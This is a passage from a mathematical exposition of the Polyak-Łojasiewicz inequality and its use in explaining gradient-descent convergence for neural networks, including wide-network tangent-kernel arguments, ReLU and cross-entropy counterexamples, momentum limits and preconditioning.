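A point at distance s from the origin therefore satisfies the PL inequality for every μ up to s². Under gradient flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2ab(ab − 1), so a² − b² stays constant. On the path that starts at (2, 0), this constant is 4, so a² + b² = 4 + 2b². This is at least 4, so the inequality holds along the whole path with μ = 4.

The starting loss is ½, so L(t) ≤ ½e^(−8t), and the path length is at most √(2 × ½/4) = 0.5. The flow ends where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 4, at about (2.058, 0.486). Its displacement is about 0.489, and its path length is 0.490. The bounds are tight here because the path is nearly straight and a² + b² rises only from 4 to 4.47 along it.

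This loss has no Lipschitz constant ℓ for the whole plane, since its curvature grows without limit far from the origin. But near the path the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay below 5, so a step size of 0.2 should multiply the loss by at most 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 at each step. The first two steps lead to (2, 0.4) and (2.016, 0.48), and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and then to about 0.0005.

The ball test is weaker because it doesn't use the conserved quantity. Within a distance R of (2, 0), the lowest value of a² + b² is (2 − R)², so the test requires R > 1/(2 − R), or R(2 − R) > 1. The left side never exceeds 1, so the test fails for every R, though only narrowly at R = 1. From (3, 0), the test succeeds with R = 0.5, because the PL constant is 6.25 and the path can be no longer than 0.4.

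### Four equivalent conditions near a minimum

Optimisation theorists have used several other conditions to explain fast convergence to surfaces of minimisers. In the table, D is the distance from θ to the nearest minimiser, and each condition need only hold near a given minimum.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| PL inequality | ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*) |
| Error bound | ‖∇L‖ ≥ μD |
| Quadratic growth | L − L* ≥ ½μD² |
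| Morse-Bott property | The minimisers form a smooth manifold, and the curvature is at least μ in every normal direction |

Rebjock and Boumal prove that all four conditions are equivalent if the loss has continuous second derivatives. Moving from one condition to another may reduce μ, but a small enough neighbourhood makes the reduction arbitrarily small.

- **PL to quadratic growth.** The flow from θ reaches a minimiser, so D is at most the length of its path. Rearranging D ≤ √(2(L − L*)/μ) gives quadratic growth with the same μ.
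- **Quadratic growth to the error bound.** Move a small distance t from a minimiser in a normal direction. The loss rises by at least ½μt² to leading order, so the curvature in that direction is at least μ. The gradient there has length at least μt, again to leading order.
- **Error bound to PL.** Let v be the displacement from the nearest minimiser, so that ‖v‖ = D. A Taylor expansion gives L − L* ≈ ½v·∇L, which is at most ½D‖∇L‖. The error bound replaces D with ‖∇L‖/μ, and the result is the PL inequality.
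- **Morse-Bott to quadratic growth.** This is a second-order Taylor expansion in the normal directions.
- **PL to Morse-Bott.** This is the difficult direction, because the PL inequality does not mention a manifold.

For the last direction, take a Hessian eigenvector at a minimiser with eigenvalue λ > 0. At a small distance t along it, the loss has risen by about ½λt² and the gradient has length about λt, so the PL inequality implies λ ≥ μ. The eigenvalues vary continuously along the set of minimisers, and none can lie strictly between 0 and μ, so the number k of positive eigenvalues is the same at all nearby minimisers.

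Near a given minimiser, the points where the gradient has no component along that minimiser's k curved directions form a smooth manifold of dimension d − k, by the implicit function theorem. This manifold contains all the nearby minimisers. Rebjock and Boumal show that close to the minimiser, the gradient lies almost entirely in the k curved directions. At nearby points on the manifold, the whole gradient is therefore zero, and by the PL inequality these points are minimisers. The manifold and the set of minimisers therefore coincide near the given minimiser.

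The equivalence lets us derive a convergence rate from the geometry of the solution set. If the Jacobian of a smooth network has full rank at an exact solution, the loss has the Morse-Bott property there, so by the equivalence it also satisfies the PL inequality in some neighbourhood. Gradient descent with suitably small steps therefore converges linearly once it gets close enough to the solution. The equivalence does not determine how large the neighbourhood is.

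Without continuous second derivatives, quadratic growth need not imply the PL inequality or the error bound. The function 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|) has a continuous first derivative and is at least x², so it satisfies quadratic growth at zero. But it has other local minima arbitrarily close to zero, with positive values, so the PL inequality and the error bound both fail.

The function x²y²/(x² + y²) also has a continuous first derivative and satisfies the PL inequality with μ = ½, but its minimisers form a cross. This is impossible for a PL function with continuous second derivatives. Its Hessian would have to be zero at the crossing, because the function is flat along both lines, yet the PL inequality requires a curvature of at least μ at minimisers arbitrarily close by. The two-parameter network with target 0 has the smooth loss ½a²b², whose minimisers form the same cross, so the PL inequality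 fails near the origin.

### What a global inequality would require

If a smooth loss satisfies the PL inequality on all of parameter space, its set of minimisers is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Gradient flow carries every starting point to a minimiser, and nearby starting points to nearby minimisers, so it contracts the whole space continuously onto the set of minimisers while each minimiser stays where it is. Parameter space is in one piece and has no holes, so the same is true of the set of minimisers.

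The curve ab = 1 has two branches, so the two-parameter network cannot satisfy a global PL inequality. If it did, every point of the plane would flow to one branch or the other. The points that flow to each branch would form an open set, and two disjoint nonempty open sets cannot cover the plane. In this network, points on the line a + b = 0 flow to neither branch. They flow to the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. Points with a + b > 0 flow to the branch in the positive quadrant, and points with a + b < 0 flow to the other.

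The absence of bad stationary points would not be enough either. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, give the example

(x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)².

The function's only stationary points are its two minimisers, (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Because the minimisers are disconnected, the PL inequality must fail somewhere, and here it fails far from the origin. On the curve y = (1 + x)/x², the gradient has length 4|x(x² − 1)|. As x tends to zero along this curve, the gradient's length tends to zero while the function tends to 1.

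A second hidden neuron joins the two branches, but a global PL inequality remains impossible. In the coordinates p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2 for each neuron, the equation a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 becomes ‖p‖² = 1 + ‖q‖², so the vector p is never zero. The solution set contains the circle ‖p‖ = 1, q = 0, which cannot shrink to a point within the set because p would have to pass through zero.

Boumal and colleagues also show that every smooth function that is globally PL on ordinary d-dimensional space has the form L* + ‖φ(θ)‖², where φ is a smooth map to k dimensions whose Jacobian has rank k everywhere, and k is the number of normal directions to the solution set. Every such function is thus the loss of a nonlinear least-squares problem. The proof groups starting points by the minimiser they flow to. Each group is a smoothly deformed copy of k-dimensional space containing one minimiser, and a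 change of coordinates turns the loss on it into a sum of squares.

If the solution set is diffeomorphic to Euclidean space, a single smooth change of coordinates turns the entire loss into a convex quadratic. A solution set of dimension three or more can also be contractible without being diffeomorphic to Euclidean space. The Whitehead manifold is an example.

Ben Nejma (2025) shows in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity* that a globally PL function with continuous second derivatives and a bounded set of minimisers has exactly one minimiser, and is strongly convex wherever its value is below some level. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had obtained the result earlier in a blog post. It can fail for less smooth functions. For example, the square of max(0, |x| − 1) is PL with μ = 2, but every point from −1 to 1 minimises it. The result also doesn't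 apply to losses with unbounded solution sets, such as the loss in underdetermined linear regression, which is globally PL but not strongly convex anywhere.

One way to weaken the global inequality is to let μ depend on an upper bound on the loss. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, requires that for every ρ > 0 there is some μ > 0 for which the inequality holds at all points where L − L* ≤ ρ. Because gradient flow never raises the loss, it still converges exponentially from any starting point, with the μ for the initial value of L − L*.

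Sontag's example is logistic regression with one parameter k and two data points, whose loss is log(1 + e^k) + log(1 + e^(−2k)). The loss grows without limit in both directions, but its slope tends to 1 as k → ∞ and to −2 as k → −∞, so no single μ works for all k. Sontag proves that a loss satisfying the weaker condition still has the least-squares form and a contractible solution set. A loss whose minimisers are the two branches of ab = 1 therefore can't satisfy the weaker condition either.

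A PL inequality can still hold where the loss is below some fixed height. In the two-parameter network, if the loss is at most ρ and ρ is less than ½, then ab is at least 1 − √(2ρ). Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the PL inequality holds in that region with μ = 2(1 − √(2ρ)). For ρ = 1/8 this gives μ = 1. As ρ rises towards ½, the height of the saddle, μ falls to zero. Karimi and colleagues note in their retrospective that standard neural network losses have stationary points that are not global minima, so only local versions of the inequality can apply to them.

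### Momentum and the limits on acceleration

Momentum methods carry part of the previous step into the next. Nesterov's version first moves the parameters by a fraction β of their last displacement, then takes the gradient step from there. For strongly convex losses, this reduces the number of steps from the order of (ℓ/μ) log(1/ε) to the order of √(ℓ/μ) log(1/ε). With a condition number ℓ/μ of 10,000, that is roughly a hundredfold reduction.

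The PL inequality alone does not allow such an improvement. Yue, Fang and Lin (2022) prove in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* that every method that uses only gradients needs on the order of (ℓ/μ) log(1/ε) gradient evaluations on some PL function. Plain gradient descent is therefore optimal for PL functions, up to a constant factor.

The hard function used to prove the lower bound links many parameters in a chain. Each parameter has its own term in the loss, with a small non-convex section that makes the term flat at the starting value. At the start, only the first parameter has a nonzero gradient. Once it moves, the second can acquire a gradient, then the third, so each evaluation allows at most one more parameter to start moving. The chain consists of blocks of T parameters, and the starting values shrink by a factor of 7/8 from one block to the next. Reducing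 the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value therefore requires working through a number of blocks proportional to log(1/ε). The PL constant is proportional to 1/T, which gives the bound. The construction needs about as many parameters as steps, so it does not rule out faster methods in low dimensions.

Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, looks for an additional condition under which momentum helps. The hard function has a single minimiser and belongs to a narrower class, the strongly quasar-convex functions, for which researchers had expected momentum to help. Hermant instead requires the negative gradient to point sufficiently towards a minimiser, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the negative gradient and the direction to that minimiser. If the cosine is large enough on average along the path, Nesterov's method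 has a better guarantee than gradient descent.

Acceleration is also possible close to a minimum. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions*, assume continuous second derivatives and a PL inequality near the minimiser. Here μ and ℓ are the smallest and largest curvatures in the normal directions. With step size 4/(3ℓ + μ) and a matching β, Nesterov's method shrinks the distance to its limit by a factor arbitrarily close to

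1 − 2√μ/√(3ℓ + μ)

per step in the long run. The best factor for gradient descent is (ℓ − μ)/(ℓ + μ). With a condition number of 10,000, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 200 steps with momentum and about 11,500 without it.

This is consistent with the lower bound, because the non-convex sections that make the hard function difficult all lie away from its minimiser. Close to the minimiser the function is quadratic, with curvatures between 1 and 5 before rescaling, so even plain gradient descent converges quickly there. The local theorem does not cover the approach to this region, and its optimal β depends on μ, which is usually unknown in practice.

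## When a neural network satisfies the inequality, and when it does not

For squared loss, the tangent kernel K = JJᵀ supplies a PL constant directly. The gradient is Jᵀr, where r = F(θ) − y is the vector of errors, so

½‖∇L‖² = ½ rᵀJJᵀr = ½ rᵀKr ≥ ½ λ_min(K)‖r‖² = λ_min(K) L,

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If λ_min(K) is at least μ throughout some region, the PL inequality holds there with constant μ and with zero in place of L*. In the two-parameter network K is the single number a² + b², which agrees with the earlier direct calculation.

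K has the same rank as J, so λ_min(K) is positive only where the n rows of J are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues prove a partial converse in their paper on overparameterised systems. If K is singular at some θ, the PL inequality fails at that θ for some labels. Any y for which r is nonzero and Kr = 0 is an example, because the gradient is then zero while the loss is positive.

Extra parameters tend to make K better conditioned as well as invertible. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by replacing J with a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The expected logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K is then below 2 log(d/(d − n + 1)) + 5. For n = 10,000, this bound falls from 23.4 at d = n to 6.4 at d = 2n. The Jacobian of a real network is far from random, so a proof for networks has to control K itself.

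### Why K barely changes in a wide network

K changes with θ, so a λ_min(K) that is positive at the start of training may not stay positive. Liu and colleagues address this by showing that K hardly changes if the network is wide enough. Their networks have h hidden layers of at least m neurons each, twice-differentiable activation functions, and initial weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of inputs it receives. The argument below is for a network with a linear output layer.

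1. At the start, K is positive definite with high probability. As the width grows, K at initialisation approaches a fixed matrix, which earlier papers had proved to be positive definite unless the training inputs are degenerate.
2. Within a distance R of the start, the Hessian of each output has a spectral norm H of order at most R^(3h)/√m, up to logarithmic factors.
3. Each row of J is the gradient of one output, so inside the ball it changes by at most RH. The whole matrix J changes by at most √n RH.
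4. Let J₀ and K₀ be the values at the start, and let B be an upper bound on the spectral norm of J. Since K − K₀ = J(J − J₀)ᵀ + (J − J₀)J₀ᵀ, the kernel changes by at most 2B√n RH, and no eigenvalue can move further than that.
5. With λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of K₀, this gives λ_min(K) ≥ λ₀ − 2B√n RH. For any chosen μ below λ₀, a large enough m keeps the right side above μ throughout the ball.

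The second step carries most of the weight, and a small example shows why it holds. Place m copies of the two-parameter network side by side, so that

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)x/√m,

and train on x = 1 with target 1. Here K is the average of the m numbers aᵢ² + bᵢ², which is close to 2 at a random start whatever the width. The Hessian of the output splits into separate two-by-two blocks, one per neuron. Its spectral norm is the largest norm of any single block, not a sum over blocks, and each block has norm 1/√m.

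Under gradient flow, K and the output F satisfy

K² = K₀² + 4(F² − F₀²)/m.

From F₀ = 0 and K₀ = 2, the flow ends at F = 1 with K = √(4 + 4/m), which is 2.83 for one neuron, 2.01 for 100 neurons and 2.0001 for 10,000. For wide networks, the parameter vector travels about 0.7 whatever the value of m, but this movement is spread over 2m parameters, so with 100 neurons a typical parameter changes by only 0.05.

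The theorem also covers a nonlinear output layer. If the output activation has a slope of at least ρ at every value the network produces during training, the PL constant shrinks by at most a factor of ρ². K is generally not close to constant in such a network, yet λ_min(K) stays positive, so the PL inequality doesn't require a constant kernel. Liu and colleagues extend the result to convolutional and residual networks. They expect it to hold for ReLU too, but their proof needs second derivatives.

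### How large a ball and how wide a network

The ball has to be large enough to contain a solution. Liu and colleagues use the radius

R = 2B‖r₀‖/μ,

where r₀ is the vector of errors at the start. This is large enough for gradient descent with small steps, while the path-length argument gives the smaller radius ‖r₀‖/√μ for gradient flow. No argument could make the ball arbitrarily small, because the outputs change by at most B per unit of distance and every solution is therefore at least ‖r₀‖/B away.

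Substituting the Hessian bound into the fifth step gives the sufficient width

m of order nR^(6h+2)/(λ₀ − μ)²,

again up to logarithmic factors. (With a nonlinear output, μ/ρ² replaces μ.) This looks proportional to n, but R grows with n as well. Suppose that λ₀, μ and B stay fixed and each output starts with an error of about one. Then ‖r₀‖ and R grow like √n, and the width needed for one hidden layer grows like n⁵. For two hidden layers it grows like n⁸. A thousand training equations would call for something like 10¹⁵ neurons in a single hidden layer, before constants. Even this is optimistic, since B can itself grow like √n.

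No practical network comes near these widths. The theorem shows how width can produce a PL inequality, but explaining networks of ordinary size requires other arguments.

### Routes that need less width

*Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2026) proves convergence for networks of any fixed width and depth, but requires a strong condition on the data. Its criterion for a nonnegative loss is 4L₀ < r²α, where L₀ is the starting loss and α is the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L in a ball of radius r. In our notation α is 2μ, so the criterion becomes √(2L₀/μ) < r, which is the earlier test for whether a ball is large enough to contain the whole path. Chatterjee's new contribution is a way to satisfy this test.

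The training inputs must be linearly independent, and the activation functions must be smooth, strictly increasing and zero at zero. Let qₛ(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to the weighted sum entering first-layer neuron s. The first-layer weights alone contribute (xᵢ · xⱼ) Σₛ qₛ(xᵢ)qₛ(xⱼ) to entry (i, j) of K. Hence λ_min(K) is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products xᵢ · xⱼ, which is positive because the inputs are linearly independent, multiplied by Σₛ minᵢ qₛ(xᵢ)².

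The second factor could still vanish, because qₛ sums products of weights along different routes through the network, and products of opposite sign can cancel. Chatterjee prevents this by starting with positive weights in the later hidden layers and choosing a ball small enough to keep them positive. He sets the first-layer weights and all biases to zero, so every output starts at zero and the initial loss depends only on the labels. Larger output weights then raise K without raising the initial loss, and the criterion holds once they are large enough. In his experiments, networks initialised this way trained substantially faster than networks of the same width with standard random initialisation.

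The training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the input dimension. With MNIST images compressed to 256 numbers, the theorem covers at most 256 images. A linear model or a network with one hidden neuron could fit those exactly, so the theorem applies only where fitting is easy. Chatterjee explicitly makes no claim about training sets much larger than the input dimension.

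Two-layer linear networks allow ordinary widths without that restriction. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, study losses of the form ℓ(W₁W₂ᵀ), where ℓ is strongly convex in the product matrix. No positive PL constant works for all W₁ and W₂, but each step of gradient descent has its own. If c is the strong convexity constant of ℓ, the constant at the current weights is c times the smallest value of

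‖GW₂‖² + ‖GᵀW₁‖²

over matrices G of norm one. In the two-parameter network c = 1 and this value is a² + b².

The PL constant can still approach zero if both factors shrink together. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂ᵀW₂, which is a² − b² in the two-parameter network. Xu and colleagues show that gradient descent with suitably limited step sizes changes the imbalance only slightly. The PL constant stays bounded away from zero, and convergence is linear, if the initial imbalance is large enough or the initial product is close enough to the solution.

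If the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as inputs and outputs combined, weights drawn independently from any continuous distribution meet the starting condition with probability one. For 256 inputs and 10 outputs, that means 266 neurons. This result gives no lower bound on the constant. A second result does, but it requires a width that grows polynomially with the numbers of inputs and outputs.

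Very deep networks pose a separate problem for the wide-network theorem, because its exponent 6h + 2 grows with depth. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, take the infinite-depth limit of a residual network, in which each layer adds a small correction to the previous layer's output. They describe the weights in each layer by a probability distribution and train by gradient flow on these distributions. A local PL inequality gives convergence to a global minimiser from well-chosen starts if the network has enough distinct features and the starting loss is small enough. Because the inequality is local, the loss may still have saddles elsewhere.

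Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, address nonlinear networks of finite width by assuming much of what the wide-network theorem proves. They start from a region around the initial weights that their earlier work had constructed for networks whose width is at least of the order of the cube of the depth. If r is the radius of the region and K changes by at most κ per unit of distance, then the PL inequality holds with

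μ = λ₀ − κr.

The theorem assumes that λ₀ is positive, that such a κ exists, that κr is less than λ₀, and that gradient descent with a fixed step size never leaves the region. Their earlier work proves that the iterates stay inside, but only for a step size that decreases over time. Here they prove that these assumptions imply linear convergence, using the same eigenvalue bound as the wide-network proof. They do not compute κ or r for any network, so they have not shown that the theorem applies to any of their training runs.

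### Measuring the constant during training

The runs are still useful because Aich and colleagues tracked the relevant quantities directly. They trained networks with four hidden layers to distinguish 3s from 8s in 11,982 MNIST images, using a smooth activation function, squared loss and 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent. They average the loss over examples and divide K by n to match, which leaves the form of the PL inequality unchanged.

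At every step they computed the ratio ½‖∇L‖²/(L − L_end), where L_end is the final training loss. If L_end is the minimum, the PL inequality requires this ratio to have a positive lower bound. They computed eigenvalues of K on a fixed subset of 100 images. The table gives four of their five runs.

| Width | Step size | λ_min at start | λ_min at end | Distance moved | Lowest PL ratio, steps 20–200 |
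|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.17 | 6.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.025 | 1.87 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.148 | 0.109 | 0.16 | 14.4 |

The smallest eigenvalue at the start of training roughly doubles each time the width doubles. It then changes by at most 22% at widths 128 and 512. At width 1,024, the larger step size moves the parameters more than ten times as far and reduces the eigenvalue by 83%. Halving the step size largely prevents this. Greater width therefore helps only if the step size stays small enough for the network.

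The ratio of 6.9 at width 512 is far above what the theorem could guarantee. Aich and colleagues compare it with a theoretical constant of about 0.06, which comes from a subset of 100 images. The constant for the full training set is much smaller. The full matrix's smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed that of the block for those 100 images, because the matrix is symmetric, and it is divided by 11,982 instead of 100. By the end of training, the full constant is at most 0.062 × 100/11,982, or about 0.0005.

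With a step size of 0.001, the theorem's bound for such a constant guarantees only that the loss gap halves within 1.3 million steps. The observed gap was multiplied by 0.9851 at each step, so it halved in 46 steps. This is a concrete example of Bach's objection to small PL constants.

The choice of L_end also makes the result look better than it is. The ratio tends to infinity at the last step by construction, so the table stops at step 200. The network of width 512 finished with a loss of 0.049, well short of an exact fit. Its loss could converge rapidly towards 0.049 and still converge very slowly from there to zero.

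Aich and colleagues also trained a residual convolutional network with 736,293 parameters on 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used random batches, momentum and a step size that decreased over time. The lowest ratios in three runs were 11.9, 7.0 and 8.0, and the loss ended near 0.0084. The network was too large for them to track the eigenvalues of K, so these runs show a PL-like ratio along the path but not its cause.

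### Only the direction of the error matters

The gap between the two rates has a simple algebraic source. Without the step that brings in the smallest eigenvalue, the derivation gives the exact identity

½‖∇L‖² = (rᵀKr/‖r‖²) L.

The fraction is a Rayleigh quotient, a weighted average of the eigenvalues of K in which each weight is the share of the squared error along the corresponding eigenvector. It equals λ_min(K) only if the error lies entirely along an eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, where it decays slowest. λ_min(K) is therefore a lower bound that holds even for the worst possible labels, and the fraction is usually well above it for real labels.

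The worst case can be pessimistic when the training set contains near-duplicates. For any two scalar training outputs, λ_min(K) is at most half the squared distance between their rows of J, so a single pair of almost identical images forces μ close to zero. The slow direction is the one in which the two errors differ. If the images have the same label, their errors are almost equal and the slow direction hardly matters. If one is mislabelled, training has to separate their outputs, which happens slowly.

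The same identity also applies when the training equations outnumber the parameters. In that case K has rank at most d < n, so λ_min(K) = 0 at every θ. But Robin, Scaman and Lelarge point out in *Convergence beyond the over-parameterized regime using Rayleigh quotients* that convergence needs only a lower bound on the quotient for the errors that actually occur.

Suppose the two-parameter network has to fit the targets 1, 2 and 3 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, so that there are more equations than parameters. The error vector is always (ab − 1)(1, 2, 3). K has eigenvalue 14(a² + b²) in that direction and zero in the two orthogonal directions. The PL inequality therefore holds with constant 14(a² + b²), even though K is singular everywhere.

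To bound the quotient in less obvious cases, Robin and colleagues use the fact that rᵀKr/‖r‖² is the largest value of

(r · Jv)²/(‖r‖²‖v‖²)

over nonzero parameter changes v. It is therefore enough to exhibit one change v whose effect on the outputs, Jv, lines up well with the error and is not too small. The argument still works as the number of examples tends to infinity, so it can apply to the expected loss over a whole data distribution. In exchange, it needs information about the labels, such as knowing that they come from a function the network can represent. Someone has to find a suitable v at every point the flow might visit, and for realistic networks that remains difficult.

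### ReLU networks with a few spare neurons

Safran and colleagues study shallow ReLU networks in which a learning network is trained to imitate a teacher network, with the loss averaged over the Gaussian input distribution. They prove that if the learning network has even one more neuron than the teacher, the PL inequality fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimiser at which the loss is differentiable.

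At such a minimiser, at least two of the learning network's neurons together reproduce one teacher neuron. Their weight vectors point in the same direction and add up to the teacher's vector. Adding εu to one vector and subtracting it from another, where u is perpendicular to both, tilts the two in opposite directions without changing the sum. The output therefore stays correct on every input that activates both neurons or neither, and is wrong only on a thin wedge of inputs that activate just one.

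The wedge has probability of order ε, and the error inside it is of order ε, so the loss is of order ε³. The gradient integrates this error over the wedge, so ‖∇L‖ is of order ε² and ‖∇L‖² is of order ε⁴. The ratio of ‖∇L‖² to the loss is therefore of order ε and tends to zero as the point approaches the minimiser. The loss is flat to second order in a direction that is not tangent to the set of minimisers, so the Morse-Bott property fails.

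This does not contradict the wide-network theorem, because that theorem concerns a finite training set. For small enough ε, the wedge contains no training inputs (barring one exactly on its edge), so the training loss remains zero and the tilt moves along the solution surface. But ε has to be smaller when there are more examples, so the neighbourhood where the inequality holds can be tiny. A large training set can therefore make a mildly overparameterised network behave like the Gaussian case at every distance that matters in practice.

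Safran and colleagues also find that the bad directions are exceptional. They consider a minimiser at which equally many neurons share each teacher neuron, and displace each neuron at right angles to its weight vector. For small displacements, the curvature along the displacement is positive unless the movements cancel within every group that shares a teacher neuron, which does not happen in a random direction. Gradient descent with small random perturbations then gets close to a minimiser if a similar curvature bound also holds in a full neighbourhood. Safran and colleagues support this assumption with numerical experiments but do not prove it.

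Extra neurons can help training further from the solutions. In an earlier study, two of the same researchers found that gradient descent often gets stuck in poor local minima when the trained network has the same number of neurons as the teacher. With two extra neurons, they found no such minima in experiments with networks of up to 20 neurons. Safran and colleagues give a partial explanation: splitting a suitable neuron in two turns a poor local minimum into a saddle, from which the loss can decrease. Their proof assumes that the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors sum to at most the number of teacher neurons. Every local minimum they found, in at least 500 runs for each network size from 6 to 100, met that condition. Overparameterisation can therefore make training more reliable even though it destroys the PL inequality near the solutions.

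### Cross-entropy and the missing minimiser

Cross-entropy has no finite minimiser when a classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, and the PL inequality fails as the outputs grow. In the simplest case there is one example and one parameter, with loss L = log(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope has size 1 − e^(−L), so the ratio in the PL inequality is

½‖∇L‖²/L = (1 − e^(−L))²/(2L),

which is close to L/2 when the loss is small. It is about 0.005 at a loss of 0.01 and 0.00005 at a loss of 0.0001, so no fixed μ works all the way down. Under gradient flow the loss eventually falls like 1/t.

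Robin and colleagues replace the PL inequality with a more flexible one, named after Kurdyka and Łojasiewicz. Suppose there is an increasing function φ with φ′(L)‖∇L‖² ≥ μ wherever the loss is not zero. By the chain rule, φ(L) then falls at a rate of at least μ under gradient flow. Choosing φ = log gives exponential convergence. For the logistic example at small losses, a suitable choice is φ(L) = −1/L, which gives

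L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L(0) + μt).

The tangent kernel K still enters in the same way. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, then ‖∇L‖² = gᵀKg, so we need a lower bound on the Rayleigh quotient for g instead of r. Robin and colleagues use this approach to prove a convergence rate for multiclass logistic regression. With cross-entropy instead of squared loss, the loss still converges to zero, but no longer at a linear rate.

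Another option is to penalise large weights, which restores a finite minimiser. For example, the linear-network theorem of Xu and colleagues covers logistic loss with a squared penalty on the product matrix. The minimiser then balances fit to the data against the size of the penalty, so it gives the training labels probabilities below one.

### Networks whose features change

In the wide-network theorem, K barely changes, and training resembles linear regression on features fixed at random before training. Practical networks usually learn their features, and Xu and colleagues cite work showing that networks perform substantially worse on new data when their features stay fixed. If the PL inequality held only in this regime, it would not explain why most practical networks converge.

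The two-parameter network shows that a PL inequality can hold at the end of training even after the parameters have changed a lot. If training starts at a = b = 0.01, close to the saddle at the origin, both parameters grow a hundredfold and the PL constant a² + b² rises from 0.0002 to 2. A bound based on the lowest value along the path guarantees only that the loss halves within 1,733 units of time. The loss actually halves in about 4.2 units, most of which the flow spends leaving the saddle. From then on the constant is of order one, and the PL inequality describes the convergence well.

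Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, prove that a nonlinear network can follow the same pattern. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, small random starting weights and training inputs that are orthogonal to one another. Training by gradient flow passes through four phases:

1. The neurons remain tiny but turn, and the relevant ones line up with one of two directions, which correspond to the positive and the negative labels.
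2. The neurons aligned with the positive labels grow until the network nearly fits those labels.
3. After a slow passage near a saddle, the neurons aligned with the negative labels grow and nearly fit the rest.
4. A local PL inequality takes over, and the flow converges exponentially to a point of zero loss.

The PL inequality fails near the saddle between the two growth phases. The loss there is not small because the network has hardly begun to fit the negative labels, but the gradient is small because the neurons that will fit them are still tiny. Boursier and colleagues therefore had to analyse the first three phases by other means. They use a PL argument only for the last phase, adapted from an earlier version of Chatterjee's work.

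The theorem doesn't require an overparameterised network, but it does need at least one neuron with a positive output weight to start out active on all the positively labelled inputs, and another with a negative output weight to start out active on all the negatively labelled ones. The main restriction is that the inputs must be orthogonal, which makes neurons turn and grow at separate times. In the paper's experiments with more general data, the two processes overlapped. It is therefore unclear how far the pattern extends, but it suggests that in networks that learn features, the PL inequality governs only the final stage of convergence, and something else has to bring the parameters to that stage.

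### Language models

Large language models violate several assumptions of the exact-fit theory. They train on cross-entropy, and their training equations typically far outnumber their parameters. A hypothetical model with one billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trained on 20 billion tokens, must satisfy 10¹⁵ scalar equations, or a million per parameter. The equations also conflict when the same context appears in the data with two different continuations, because no parameter setting can predict both with certainty. The lowest possible loss is then above zero.

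When a model sees most of its data only once, training is closer to minimising an expected loss over a distribution than to solving a fixed system of equations. The most relevant arguments are then those that still apply when data is unlimited, such as the Rayleigh quotient bounds. The Gaussian counterexample of Safran and colleagues is relevant for the same reason.

Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by suggesting that a large model may behave as if it were overparameterised until the loss is fairly low, even if no exact solution exists. If ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL wherever the loss exceeds some threshold ε, at least along the training path, then gradient flow brings the loss from L₀ down to ε within time log(L₀/ε)/(2μ), by the same proof as before. The proof does not cover losses below ε, where there may be poor local minima, but this may not matter if training stops early.

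They offer this as a conjecture about large systems. Testing it on a language model would be hard, because the test would have to show that the threshold lies above the unknown lowest loss and that the PL ratio stays well above zero over the whole path. Aich and colleagues could not apply their method for computing the spectrum of K even to a network with fewer than a million parameters, so it is not feasible for a language model. They list the conditioning of K in practical convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as an open empirical question. The ratio ½‖∇L‖²/(L − L*) is easier to measure, because it needs only the gradient and the loss, but its value depends heavily on the guess for L*. A suitable choice of L* can also make many slower loss curves look exponential over a limited stretch, so a smooth fall in a language model's loss is weak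 evidence for a PL inequality.

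## How a preconditioner changes the speed of convergence

Under gradient flow, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel K set the rates at which the training errors decay, and the smallest eigenvalue can be tiny. A preconditioner P replaces K with a different matrix. How much this speeds up convergence depends on how P is aligned with the Jacobian, but the eigenvalues of P alone are enough for a first estimate.

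### A rate from the eigenvalues of P alone

Suppose that the eigenvalues of P stay between p_min and p_max, both positive, while P itself may vary with θ and with time. Suppose also that the loss satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ and that L* = 0. Under the flow dθ/dt = −P∇L,

dL/dt = −∇LᵀP∇L ≤ −p_min‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μp_min L,

and therefore

L(t) ≤ e^(−2μp_min t) L₀.

The path length takes one more step. The speed of the flow is ‖P∇L‖. Write q for √(∇LᵀP∇L), so that √L changes at the rate −q²/(2√L). The PL inequality gives q ≥ √(2μp_min L). Since ‖P∇L‖² = ∇LᵀP²∇L ≤ p_max q², we also have q ≥ ‖P∇L‖/√p_max. Using one bound for each factor of q² gives

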